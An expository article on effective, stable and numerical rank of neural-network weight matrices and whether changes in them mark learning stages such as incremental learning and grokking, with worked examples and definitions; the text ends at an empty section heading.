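# Effective, stable and numerical rank of weight matrices as markers of learning stages

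## Singular values, learning stages and what a marker must show

Effective rank, stable rank and numerical rank are approximate counts of how many independent directions a matrix uses. Researchers compute them on the weight matrices of neural networks at intervals during training to test whether learning passes through distinct stages. In some networks that start from very small weights, the count rises in steps, one for each part of the task that the network learns. In others, it falls around the time the network "groks", meaning that it generalizes to new examples long after memorizing the training examples. Researchers still dispute whether these changes mark real transitions in learning or only reflect the settings that the experimenter chose.

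### Weight matrices and singular values

A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers to produce another list. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple function to each entry of the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The multiplication is a linear map, which means that doubling x doubles Wx, and that W(x + y) = Wx + Wy for any two inputs x and y.

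The singular value decomposition breaks any such map into independent stretches. Every matrix W has perpendicular input directions v1, v2, ... and perpendicular output directions u1, u2, ..., all of length one, along with non-negative numbers σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ ..., called the singular values. W sends each vi to σi times ui. This gives W = σ1u1v1ᵀ + σ2u2v2ᵀ + ..., where each term responds to one input direction and produces one output direction.

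The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* works through the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The matrix sends the direction (1, 1)/√2 to (3, 9)/√2, a vector of length √45, or about 6.71. It sends the perpendicular direction (−1, 1)/√2 to (−3, 1)/√2, of length √5, or about 2.24. The two outputs are also perpendicular, so their lengths are the singular values, σ1 = √45 and σ2 = √5. The matrix is the sum of a strong piece with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) and a weak piece with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The singular values are not obvious from the matrix's entries, and they differ from its eigenvalues, which are 3 and 5.

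Two common measures of a matrix's size depend only on its singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50. Chen proves in the lecture notes *Matrix norm and low-rank approximation* that it also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, here √(45 + 5). The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any input, and equals σ1. Stable rank compares the two norms because the Frobenius norm depends on every singular value, while the spectral norm depends only on the largest.

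Singular values also measure the error from removing some of a matrix's directions. Keeping only the terms of the sum with the k largest singular values gives the closest rank-k matrix to the original, and the error in the spectral norm is exactly the next singular value. In the example, deleting the weak term gives an error of √5.

### Why exact rank is almost always full

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The rank of an m × n matrix is at most the smaller of m and n, and a matrix that reaches this limit has full rank.

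Exact rank is a poor count of the directions that matter because it counts a singular value of one billionth as much as one of a thousand. *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* gives a 4×4 matrix of rank 3, with singular values 3, 2, 1 and 0. Changing one of its zero entries to 1/60,000 raises the rank to 4, but only the last singular value changes, from 0 to 1/60,000. In general, no singular value changes by more than the size of the change to the matrix, but the exact rank can jump even when that change is tiny.

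Networks start from random weights, which give full rank. A 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) falls below rank 2 only if ad = bc, and four numbers drawn independently from a continuous distribution satisfy that equation with probability zero. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) proves the corresponding result for random matrices of any shape.

The usual training method, gradient descent, generally preserves this property. It computes the direction in weight space along which the loss (a measure of error on the training examples) rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a random subset of the examples at each step. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, proved that for almost every step size neither method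 can map a set of starting weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume. Matrices below full rank form a set of zero volume, so after any finite number of steps, a randomly initialized network still has matrices of full exact rank with probability one.

That argument does not extend to AdamW, the optimizer in most grokking experiments, which adapts the step size of each weight separately. It also allows a matrix to come very close to low rank, and *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) proves a result about such closeness. Measurements still agree with the theory. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) examined large image classifiers such as AlexNet and Inception and found that stable rank had decreased while the matrices kept full exact rank. They could make a small network lose nearly all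 its exact rank only with extreme penalties on the size of the weights. Exact rank therefore stays at its maximum through almost any normal training run, so researchers who want to track changes in rank need an approximate count.

### Two settings and two phenomena

Two of the experimenter's choices matter throughout. Initialization scale is the size of the random weights at the start of training. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, so a weight shrinks toward zero unless gradient updates keep rebuilding it. With the AdamW optimizer, that fraction is the quoted weight decay times the learning rate, the setting that scales the steps. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with a weight decay of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.001, so weight decay multiplied the weights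 by 0.999 at every step. Over 4,000 steps, decay alone would shrink each weight to about 2% of its initial value.

In incremental learning, a network acquires the components of its target one after another. Suppose a network computes the product W2W1 of two weight matrices and has to reproduce the matrix from the 2×2 example, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The loss is the squared Frobenius norm of the difference. If both matrices start near zero, their product does too, and the loss begins near 50 and hardly moves for a while. Then the strong component forms and the loss drops by σ1² = 45, to a second plateau at 5. Later the weak component forms and the loss falls to zero. The loss curve is therefore a staircase, and the learned map gains one direction at each step down.

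The components arrive separately because strong ones grow faster than weak ones in deep linear networks (products of matrices like this one). *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) traces this property to earlier theory, which assumes that successive layers start out balanced. A small initialization lets the difference in speed show. It also affects which solution training reaches when the data allow more than one. For example, when only some entries of a matrix are known, gradient descent on a product of two matrices could fill in the rest in many ways. According to *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024), small steps and a start close to zero tend to lead to a low-rank answer, even when nothing in the set-up limits the rank.

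Grokking is a different phenomenon, and its standard test task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 60 + 50 gives 13, the remainder after dividing 110 by 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. The experimenter trains the network on some of them and tests it on the rest. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so the network isn't told that 5 lies between 4 and 6. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who first described the phenomenon in *Grokking*, compared the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

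A network can fit its training problems by memorizing them, but this does not help it solve problems it has not seen. Power and colleagues were surprised to find that a network that had memorized its training problems sometimes learned to solve the unseen ones much later. In their most dramatic example, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half improved very little before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

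The delay before generalization depends on how scarce the training data are. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20% of the addition table, or 1,882 sums, because networks trained on larger fractions generalize without the delay. On a related task, multiplying permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that at training fractions around 25–30%, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%.

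Mehendale and Chopra date memorization to the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and the onset of grokking to the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%. All 29 of their transformers that grokked had memorized their training sums by step 250, and their grokking onsets fell between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

### Four tests for a marker

A marker of a learning stage is a quantity whose change indicates that the network has passed from one stage to the next. Rank measures are attractive candidates because they can be computed from the weights alone, without test data. To count as a marker, a measure should pass four tests.

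A marker of a learning stage should change when the behaviour changes. This is hard to establish when rank falls after both memorization and the onset of grokking, because the fall could mark either. The onset varies among the transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, which helps separate the two explanations. A fall tied to memorization would come at about the same step in every run, whereas one tied to grokking would move with the onset. The timing can only be matched approximately, because the transition is gradual. Test accuracy in those runs already averaged about 16% at 3,000 steps before the onset, and the 95% threshold used to date the onset is only a convention.

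The measure should also stay steady in runs without a transition, which serve as negative controls. One way to produce such a run is to shuffle the answers, so that the network can only memorize them. Another is to lower the weight decay until the network memorizes the training data but does not go on to generalize. Some tasks provide controls without either change. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks of Power and colleagues never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table to train on.

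The Fourier inverse participation ratio fails this test. It is high when each unit's weights follow a single cosine wave over the 97 numbers, as they do in networks that have learned modular addition. Mehendale and Chopra found that it rose before the onset in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked and in all five networks trained on shuffled answers, so it tracks training progress in general. The outcome for rank may be less clear-cut, since a measure can fall in every run but fall further in those that grok. That would still be evidence, though weaker than if the measure didn't fall in the controls at all.

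Hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, should not fully determine the measure. If weight decay alone determined how the rank changed, the experimenter would learn nothing new about learning from plotting it. Weight decay also affects whether a network groks. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) covers 280 runs on four modular operations, and the share that grokked within 10,000 passes through the data rose from 7 of 40 at a weight decay of 0.003 to 40 of 40 at 0.07. Anyone who compares grokking runs at high weight decay with failed runs at low weight decay therefore cannot tell whether a difference in rank is related to grokking or only to weight decay.

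A better comparison holds the settings fixed and varies only the random seed, which determines the initial weights. In a small example from Mehendale and Chopra, fourteen of their first fifteen transformers, all with a weight decay of 1.0, grokked within 25,000 steps and one did not. One failed run is weak evidence on its own. Grokking without weight decay is also informative, and Power and colleagues report it in their million-step example. For incremental learning, the important setting is initialization scale, because the steps may be harder to tell apart when the initial weights are large.

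Finally, the answer should not depend on which rank measure the researcher picks. Effective rank is computed from the entropy of the singular values, stable rank from their squares relative to the largest, and numerical rank from a threshold, so the three can disagree about the same matrix. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network with a single hidden layer. The stable rank of its first matrix peaked around the onset, near step 12,600, and then began to fall, while the effective rank of the same matrix stayed near its maximum until about step 19,000. The two measures therefore place the start of the decline more than 6,000 steps apart. This disagreement need not invalidate a marker if the definitions explain it, but a result that holds for only one measure does not support a claim about rank in general.

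### Marking a transition and causing it

A quantity could pass all four tests without influencing learning. Calling rank a marker means that an observer can infer the learning stage from it. Whether rank is also a cause depends on whether the network would generalize earlier if someone forced the rank down early and changed nothing else.

Suppose that training gradually removes the components a network used for memorizing. Rank would fall because fewer components remain, and test accuracy would rise because the memorizing components no longer interfere with the general solution. Rank and accuracy would then change together, at the expected time and only in the runs that grok, without either causing the other. The network may also find the general solution first and lose the surplus directions afterwards.

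Timing can rule out some of these accounts but can't establish causation. A fall in rank that begins only after test accuracy has risen did not start the rise, but an earlier fall might have, or both might have a common cause. To decide between these two possibilities, researchers have to intervene, usually by capping the rank. They write a weight matrix as a product AB with a small inner dimension, which limits its rank throughout training. This form changes how gradient descent moves the matrix even when the inner dimension is large, so the fair comparison is with a network in the same product form but without the cap.

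## Three definitions of approximate rank

Effective rank, stable rank and numerical rank each reduce the singular values of a matrix to a single number. They don't depend on the directions ui and vi, so two matrices with the same singular values get the same number, even if they transform an input very differently. The measures differ in how much a small singular value adds. A matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 has an exact rank of 4, an effective rank of about 2.97 and a stable rank of 1.30. Its numerical rank is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, and a threshold above 1 would lower it.

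### Effective rank

The entropy-based measure comes from signal processing, where engineers sometimes have to adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Gradient descent cannot minimize the exact rank, because rank takes only whole-number values. The usual workaround was to minimize one chosen singular value, but this required knowing the target rank in advance and ignored the other singular values. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a rank that can take non-integer values.

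The calculation starts by dividing each singular value by the sum of them all:

pk = σk / (σ1 + σ2 + ...)

These shares are non-negative and add up to one, so they form a probability distribution. Its Shannon entropy is

H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + ...)

The entropy H is zero when one share equals 1, and it grows as the shares become more even. Zero singular values add nothing to it. The effective rank is exp(H), which converts the entropy to a count, since k equal shares have entropy ln k and exp(ln k) = k.

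In the example, the singular values add up to 18, so their shares are 0.556, 0.278, 0.111 and 0.056. These contribute 0.3266, 0.3558, 0.2441 and 0.1606 to the entropy, which totals 1.0871, so the effective rank is exp(1.0871), or about 2.97. The smallest singular value is a tenth of the largest but contributes about half as much entropy. Effective rank therefore depends heavily on the small singular values when there are many of them.

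Roy and Vetterli proved that 1 ≤ effective rank ≤ exact rank. The effective rank equals 1 only when the matrix has one nonzero singular value, and equals the exact rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant, transposing it, or rotating its inputs or outputs leaves each singular value's share of their sum unchanged, so the effective rank stays the same. Their example is a 4×4 matrix with first row (1, ρ, ρ², ρ), where ρ is a correlation and each later row is the one above shifted cyclically by one place. At ρ = 0 the four singular values are equal and the effective rank is 4. It drops to about 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.9, while the exact rank stays at 4 until the correlation reaches ±1.

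They also interpreted this value as the average number of significant dimensions, adapting a result that Campbell published in 1960. The argument starts with R independent copies of a random vector whose components along perpendicular directions are uncorrelated and have variances σ1, σ2 and so on. Multiplying together one entry from each copy gives a product that expands into a sum, with one term for every way of assigning a direction to each copy. With four directions there are 4^R terms, and the variance of each is the product of the corresponding σ's. Most terms are negligible, so keeping only K of them is enough to make the relative error of the sum vanish as R grows, where the R-th root of K tends to exp(H). In the example, K is roughly 2.97^R out of 4^R terms, as if each vector had 2.97 dimensions instead of 4.

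This interpretation treats the singular values as variances, which is not the natural reading for a layer of a network. If the input to a weight matrix W has uncorrelated entries of variance one, the output has variance σk² along the direction uk. The same argument applied to that output leads to the squared-spectrum effective rank, which uses the shares

qk = σk² / (σ1² + σ2² + ...)

and the same entropy formula. The squared values in the example are 100, 25, 4 and 1, which add up to 130, and the squared-spectrum effective rank is about 1.94. Neither version is wrong, but the "average number of dimensions" belongs to a different random vector in each case.

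Both versions need all the singular values. Computing them takes on the order of mn² operations for an m × n matrix with m ≥ n, according to *Fast randomized numerical rank estimation for numerically low-rank matrices* (Meier and Nakatsukasa, 2024). A 512 × 128 matrix, a typical size in grokking experiments, takes on the order of 8 million operations, which is trivial, but a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix takes on the order of a trillion at every checkpoint.

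### Stable rank

Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm:

stable rank = (σ1² + σ2² + ...) / σ1²

In stable rank, the strongest direction counts as 1, and every other direction counts as the square of its strength relative to the strongest. The four directions in the example count as 1, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, so the stable rank is 1.30. The weakest direction adds almost nothing to this total, though it adds more to effective rank.

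Rudelson and Vershynin (2007), in *Sampling from large matrices*, used this ratio to study how to approximate matrices too large for a computer's working memory by picking rows at random, with rows with larger norms more likely to be picked. They proved that a number of rows proportional to r log r is enough for a given accuracy, where r is the stable rank. For the same stable rank, their bound is no higher for a matrix with a million rows than for one with a thousand.

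Like effective rank, stable rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, equals the exact rank only when the nonzero singular values are all equal, and does not change when every weight doubles. It can be far below the exact rank. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives the example of an n × n matrix whose singular values halve successively (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). Its exact rank is n, but its stable rank stays below 4/3 however large n becomes. As n grows, the effective rank of the same matrix approaches 4 and its squared-spectrum effective rank approaches about 2.12.

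Stable rank also takes the least computation of the measures. The Frobenius norm requires one pass through the entries, and σ1 can be found without computing the other singular values, by multiplying a vector alternately by W and its transpose until the vector's direction settles.

These names are not used consistently. Rudelson and Vershynin called the ratio "numerical rank" in a paper first posted in 2005, although numerical analysts generally use that phrase for a count of singular values above a threshold. The lecture notes *Lecture 15* (Harvey, 2012) treat "stable rank" and "numerical rank" as synonyms, and Ipsen and Saibaba report "effective rank" as a third name for the same ratio. So for the example matrix, "numerical rank" could mean 1.30 or 4, and "effective rank" could mean 1.30 or 2.97. A fractional value rules out a threshold count, which is always a whole number.

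### Rules that stable and effective rank break

Deleting a column from a matrix can never raise its exact rank, but it can greatly raise its stable rank. Ipsen and Saibaba show this with a diagonal matrix that has one large entry. If the diagonal holds a single 10 and a hundred 1s, the 10 contributes 1 to the stable rank and each of the 1s contributes 0.01, for a total of 2. Deleting the column with the 10 raises the stable rank to 100, because σ1 falls from 10 to 1 while the other singular values stay the same.

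The exact rank of a product cannot exceed that of either factor, which is why a narrow layer limits the rank of a whole linear network, but the stable rank of a product can exceed that of both factors. For example, the matrix above has a stable rank of 2, and a diagonal matrix with a hundred 1s and a 0.1 in place of the 10 has a stable rank of just over 100. Their product is the identity matrix, with a stable rank of 101. In a network that computes W2W1, a low stable rank in one layer therefore does not guarantee a low stable rank in the learned map.

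Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank of A + B is at most the sum of the two effective ranks when both matrices are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. They left the general case open, but an example that Ipsen and Saibaba use against stable rank shows that the bound can fail there. Let A be diagonal with entries 1,000 and a hundred 2s, and B diagonal with entries −1,000 and a hundred −1s. Their effective ranks are about 3.4 and 2.1. The large entries cancel in A + B, leaving a hundred equal singular values and an effective rank of 100. A trained weight matrix is the sum of its initial value and the changes made by training, so low effective ranks for both parts would not guarantee a low one for the whole.

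### Numerical rank and the choice of threshold

Numerical rank is the number of singular values above a threshold. An absolute threshold τ counts every σk > τ. A relative threshold ε counts every σk > εσ1, which is the definition Meier and Nakatsukasa adopt. In the example, an absolute threshold of 0.5 gives a numerical rank of 4. A relative threshold of 0.5 puts the cutoff at 5 and gives a numerical rank of 1, because σ2 is exactly 5. "Numerical rank with threshold 0.5" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper says which kind of threshold it used. Scaling down the whole matrix can lower the absolute count but doesn't change the relative one.

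With a relative threshold ε, the numerical rank is the smallest k for which keeping only the k largest singular values leaves a spectral-norm error of at most ε times the matrix's spectral norm. That error equals σₖ₊₁, the largest singular value removed.

The energy-based rank is the smallest r for which the r largest squared singular values make up at least a fraction θ of the sum of all the squared singular values. In the example, the strongest direction accounts for 76.9% of that sum, the top two for 96.2% and the top three for 99.2%, so the energy-based rank is 2 at θ = 0.9, 3 at θ = 0.99 and 4 at θ = 0.999. The threshold limits the Frobenius norm of the deleted part, which at θ = 0.99 is at most 10% of the norm of the whole matrix. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses the energy-based rank as its main measure but points out that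 any choice of θ is arbitrary, so it also reports the entropy-based rank and the stable rank.

For some spectra the threshold hardly matters. If 20 singular values lie above 1 and the rest lie below 0.001, every absolute threshold between 0.001 and 1 gives a numerical rank of 20. Without such a gap, small differences in the values near the threshold can change the count. Meier and Nakatsukasa imagine a matrix with five singular values just above the threshold, within 10% of it, and five just below. They consider any answer within that range of ten acceptable, because someone who wants a low-rank approximation loses little by keeping a few directions too many or too few. This tolerance is less suitable for studying learning stages, where a drift of about 10% in those values would lower or raise the count by five, which would look like an event. Because they don't need an exact count, Meier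 and Nakatsukasa can estimate it from a small random compression of the matrix, using on the order of mn log n + r³ operations for an m × n matrix of numerical rank r.

Default thresholds in software are meant instead to exclude singular values that should be exactly zero but usually come out as tiny positive numbers because computers round. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, sets its default threshold at σ1 times the larger dimension of the matrix times machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next number the computer can represent. MATLAB's default is nearly the same. In single precision, machine epsilon is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the threshold for a 128×512 matrix is about 0.006% of σ1.

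An older version of the NumPy rule left out the matrix dimension. Brett (2012), in *Matrix rank default tolerance*, tested it on random 40×10 matrices with one column equal to the sum of two others, so the true rank was 9. The rule returned 10 in about 8% of cases. The current default corrects for little besides rounding error. NumPy's documentation recommends a different tolerance when the data have larger uncertainties, and an absolute tolerance when those uncertainties are absolute.

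The default threshold in effect computes exact rank, and it has the same weakness. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) applied it to the attention-head matrices of GPT2-small, a small language model, and every matrix had the maximum rank of 64. The effective ranks of the same matrices averaged fairly close to 64 but were noticeably lower for some heads, a difference that the default threshold did not detect. Researchers can also derive a more meaningful threshold from the network's behaviour, by finding how many directions are needed for its outputs.

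### One family of entropies

Effective rank and stable rank look unrelated as formulas, but they belong to one family. For any order α ≥ 0 other than 1, define

Nα = (p1^α + p2^α + ...)^(1/(1 − α))

where the sum runs over the nonzero shares. This is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of order α, a generalization of Shannon's. Ecologists use the same numbers to measure biodiversity, with the shares being the proportions of each species in a habitat. A forest with a hundred species in which one makes up nearly all the trees has an effective number of species close to 1 at high orders.

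At order 0, each nonzero share counts as 1, so N0 is the exact rank. As α approaches 1, Nα approaches exp(H), the effective rank. At order 2, Nα is 1/(p1² + p2² + ...), which physicists and neuroscientists call the participation ratio. As α grows without limit, the largest share dominates the sum and Nα approaches 1/p1.

Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, give this family for both the singular values and their squares. With squared singular values, the limit at infinite order is 1/q1 = (σ1² + σ2² + ...)/σ1², which is the stable rank. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), a paper on the Muon optimizer, uses the same identity for weight matrices.

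Choosing a measure from this family means choosing the order α and whether to square the singular values first. Raising the order never increases the count, because higher orders give more weight to the large shares. Moving from effective rank to stable rank raises the order and squares the singular values, and both changes can only lower the count.

### Why the measures always come in the same order

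For every nonzero matrix,

stable rank ≤ squared-spectrum effective rank ≤ effective rank ≤ exact rank

The left-hand inequality follows from writing the entropy of the squared shares as an average of ln(1/qk) with weights qk. No share is larger than q1, so every term is at least ln(1/q1), and so is their average. Taking exponentials shows that the squared-spectrum effective rank is at least 1/q1, the stable rank.

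To compare the two entropy-based measures, consider shares proportional to σk^t, again leaving out any zero singular values. At t = 1 these are the pk, and at t = 2 they are the qk. Squaring moves weight from weak directions to strong ones, which should make the distribution less even, and a short calculation confirms this. Let Z be the sum of all the σk^t, and let M be the average of ln σk under these shares. The logarithm of each share is t ln σk − ln Z, so the entropy is

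H(t) = ln Z − tM

The derivative of ln Z with respect to t is M, and the derivative of M is V, the variance of ln σk under the same shares. The slope of the entropy is therefore M − M − tV = −tV. A variance cannot be negative, so the entropy never rises as t goes from 1 to 2.

The same averaging argument shows that effective rank is at most the exact rank r. H is the average of ln(1/pk) with weights pk. Because the logarithm is concave, H is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/pk with the same weights. That average is r, since each nonzero singular value adds pk · (1/pk) = 1. So H ≤ ln r, and exp(H) ≤ r.

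If all the nonzero singular values are equal, the four measures coincide. Otherwise all three inequalities are strict. In the example, the four measures are 1.30, 1.94, 2.97 and 4. The gaps can be much wider. The diagonal matrix with a hundred 1s and one 10 has a stable rank of 2, a squared-spectrum effective rank of 20, an effective rank of about 89 and an exact rank of 101.

Numerical rank has no fixed place in this order, since it can take any value up to the exact rank depending on the threshold. For a given relative threshold ε, though, stable rank limits it. Every singular value above εσ1 adds more than ε² to the stable rank, so there must be fewer than (stable rank)/ε² of them. Harvey uses a version of this bound to control the error of a low-rank approximation. The bound is loose in the example, where it allows five singular values above half of σ1 and there is only one.

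The ordering applies to a single matrix at a single moment, so the measures need not rise and fall together during training.

### Conventions that make published numbers incomparable

Papers use the same name for different members of this family and rescale them in different ways. The table applies the main conventions to the matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
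|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of nonzero singular values | 4 |
| Effective rank | exp(H), unsquared shares | 2.97 |
| Order-2 rank, unsquared | 18² / 130 | 2.49 |
| Squared-spectrum effective rank | exp(H), squared shares | 1.94 |
| Participation ratio, squared | 130² / 10,642 | 1.59 |
| Stable rank | 130 / 100 | 1.30 |
| Entropy without the exponential | H, unsquared shares | 1.09 |
| Entropy divided by the rank | H / 4 | 0.27 |
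| Numerical rank, absolute threshold 0.5 | σk > 0.5 | 4 |
| Numerical rank, relative threshold 0.5 | σk > 5 | 1 |
| Energy-based rank, θ = 0.9 | top two hold 96.2% | 2 |

Papers that report effective rank differ in whether they square the singular values. Mehendale and Chopra follow Roy and Vetterli and leave them unsquared. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), which measures the vectors inside video and multimodal networks instead of the weights, squares them and also calls the result effective rank, so the difference is easy to miss. Converting one version into the other requires the full list of singular values. A researcher can also compute the squared version without noticing, because the singular values of WᵀW are the squares of those of W, so the unsquared formula applied to WᵀW gives the squared version for W.

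Some papers use the name "effective rank" for the order-2 version. In *Differential Functionalism* (2026), it means the participation ratio of the squared singular values, which equals the exact rank divided by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the squared singular values divided by their mean. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) defines "erank" by the unsquared order-2 formula, for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, on the grounds that the logarithm in Shannon's entropy is awkward to combine with matrix multiplication. Neither measure can exceed the Shannon version computed from the same shares, by the general rule for orders.

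In their work on grokking, Yunis and colleagues cite Roy and Vetterli but define effective rank as the entropy itself, without the exponential. They then divide it by the rank R of the matrix to compare layers and track them over time. For a single matrix, this measure rises and falls with Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. Comparisons between matrices of different sizes are less reliable, because the largest possible value is (ln R)/R, which is 0.038 for R = 128 and 0.012 for R = 512. The larger matrix would score about a third as high as the smaller one even if both had perfectly even singular values. Dividing the entropy by ln R, or the effective rank by R, would put the maximum at 1 for every size.

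*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) adds up the effective ranks of four weight matrices in a transformer block, so its totals can exceed the dimensions of any single matrix. *LAYERSCOPE* computes its squared measure after centering and rescaling each coordinate, and also reports an unsquared measure on the raw data. For display, it divides the two measures by different maxima.

These choices can make the same effect look several times larger or smaller. In Mehendale and Chopra's single-hidden-layer network, the effective rank of the first weight matrix fell 9% between steps 20,000 and 100,000, from 114.4 to 104.0, while the entropy without the exponential fell only 2%. Over the same period, the matrix's average Frobenius norm grew from 731 to 1,059 and its average σ1 from 112 to 218, which implies that the stable rank fell about 45%, from about 43 to about 24.

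## How scale and noise change each measure

During training, a weight matrix changes in scale and loses some of its initial randomness. Either change can alter the measured rank even when the learned directions stay the same, so a plot of rank against training step is hard to interpret without knowing how the measure responds to each.

### Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant

Multiplying W by a nonzero constant c multiplies every singular value by |c|, because cW sends each vi to cσiui and the output directions stay perpendicular.

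- For effective rank, |c| cancels from every share, as Roy and Vetterli showed, and c² cancels in the same way from the squared version.
- For stable rank, both the sum of squares and σ1² gain a factor of c², which cancels.
- For numerical rank with a relative threshold, the condition |c|σk > ε|c|σ1 is the same as σk > εσ1.
- For numerical rank with an absolute threshold, the condition |c|σk > τ is the same as σk > τ/|c|. Halving the matrix therefore has the same effect as doubling the threshold.

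Numerical rank with an absolute threshold can fall in steps that have nothing to do with learning. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 has numerical rank 4 at a threshold of 0.5. If weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at every training step and there are no gradient updates, the rank drops to 3 after about 690 training steps, to 2 after 1,390, to 1 after 2,300 and to 0 after 3,000. Effective rank, stable rank and numerical rank with a relative threshold stay constant until rounding errors affect them, because the ratios between the singular values don't change.

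*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) points out that ordinary weight decay scales all singular values by the same factor. Decay alone therefore cannot lower effective or stable rank. Either one falls only if gradient updates offset the decay more in some directions than in others.

### Rescaling single rows, neurons or layers

Scale invariance holds only when every entry of the matrix changes by the same factor. Multiplying one row by 10 changes the ratios between singular values. A 100×100 orthogonal matrix has 100 singular values of 1, and multiplying one row by 10 raises one of them to 10. The stable rank then falls from 100 to 1.99 and the effective rank from 100 to 88, while the exact rank stays at 100. With a relative threshold of 0.2, the numerical rank falls from 100 to 1. Roy and Vetterli note that swapping two rows or two columns is the only elementary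 row or column operation that preserves effective rank in general.

Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying any square matrix of exact rank r by a suitable invertible matrix raises its stable rank to r. If r is at least 2, another invertible matrix brings the stable rank as close to 1 as desired. They also show that such a multiplication can raise or lower the stable rank by a factor of at most κ², where κ is the ratio of the multiplier's largest singular value to its smallest. In the example, κ is 10, so the stable rank could fall by a factor of at most 100, and it actually falls by a factor of 50.

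This matters because uneven rescaling can often change the stable rank of a network's weight matrices without changing the network's outputs. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the weights into a ReLU unit, including its bias (the constant added to its input), grow tenfold, its output also grows tenfold. Dividing the unit's outgoing weights by 10 then restores the original function, but the stable rank of the incoming weight matrix could have fallen from 100 to 1.99, as in the example above.

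Training partly limits this freedom. For each ReLU unit, gradient descent with small steps nearly preserves the difference between the squared norms of the incoming and outgoing weights, and weight decay shrinks that difference toward zero. AdamW doesn't guarantee this because it uses a separate step size for each weight.

Rescaling whole layers is less of a problem. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, chose stable rank partly because it does not change when one layer is multiplied by a number and the next is divided by it. The same is true of effective rank and of numerical rank with a relative threshold, but an absolute threshold would give different counts for the original and rescaled networks. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, describes a similar case in residual networks, where each block adds its result to its own input.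 If a block contains two weight matrices and a ReLU, doubling the initial weights in both matrices and dividing the factor that multiplies the block's result by four leaves the network's function at initialization unchanged.

Scaling up a block relative to the input it is added to changes the effective rank of the network's map, even though the effective rank of each weight matrix stays the same. Everett measured the effective rank of the matrix of derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input. At initialization, the scales of the block and the unchanged input affected this rank only through their relative size, and the rank collapsed faster with depth when the block was stronger.

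The same problem arises when researchers stack several matrices into one before measuring, as Mehendale and Chopra do with the attention heads of their transformers. Suppose two heads each have ten equal singular values and write to perpendicular directions. The stack has a stable rank of 20 if the two heads' singular values are the same size, but only 10.1 if one head's are ten times as large as the other's.

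### The band of singular values that noise produces

A matrix of independent random numbers contains nothing learned, but it has a full set of singular values, which spread over a predictable band. Suppose the matrix has m rows and n columns, with m ≤ n, and its entries have mean zero and standard deviation s. For large matrices, the band runs from (√n − √m)s to (√n + √m)s, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes how the values are distributed within it. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this law to describe weight matrices at the start of training.

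For an n × n noise matrix whose entries have standard deviation s, the singular values range from zero to 2√n·s. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, describe their histogram as a quarter circle, highest near zero and falling to zero at the upper edge. The average singular value is 8/(3π), or about 0.85, times √n·s. The noise is therefore spread over many directions of moderate strength, and its effect on a rank measure depends on how heavily the measure weights weak directions.

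### Five learned directions in noise

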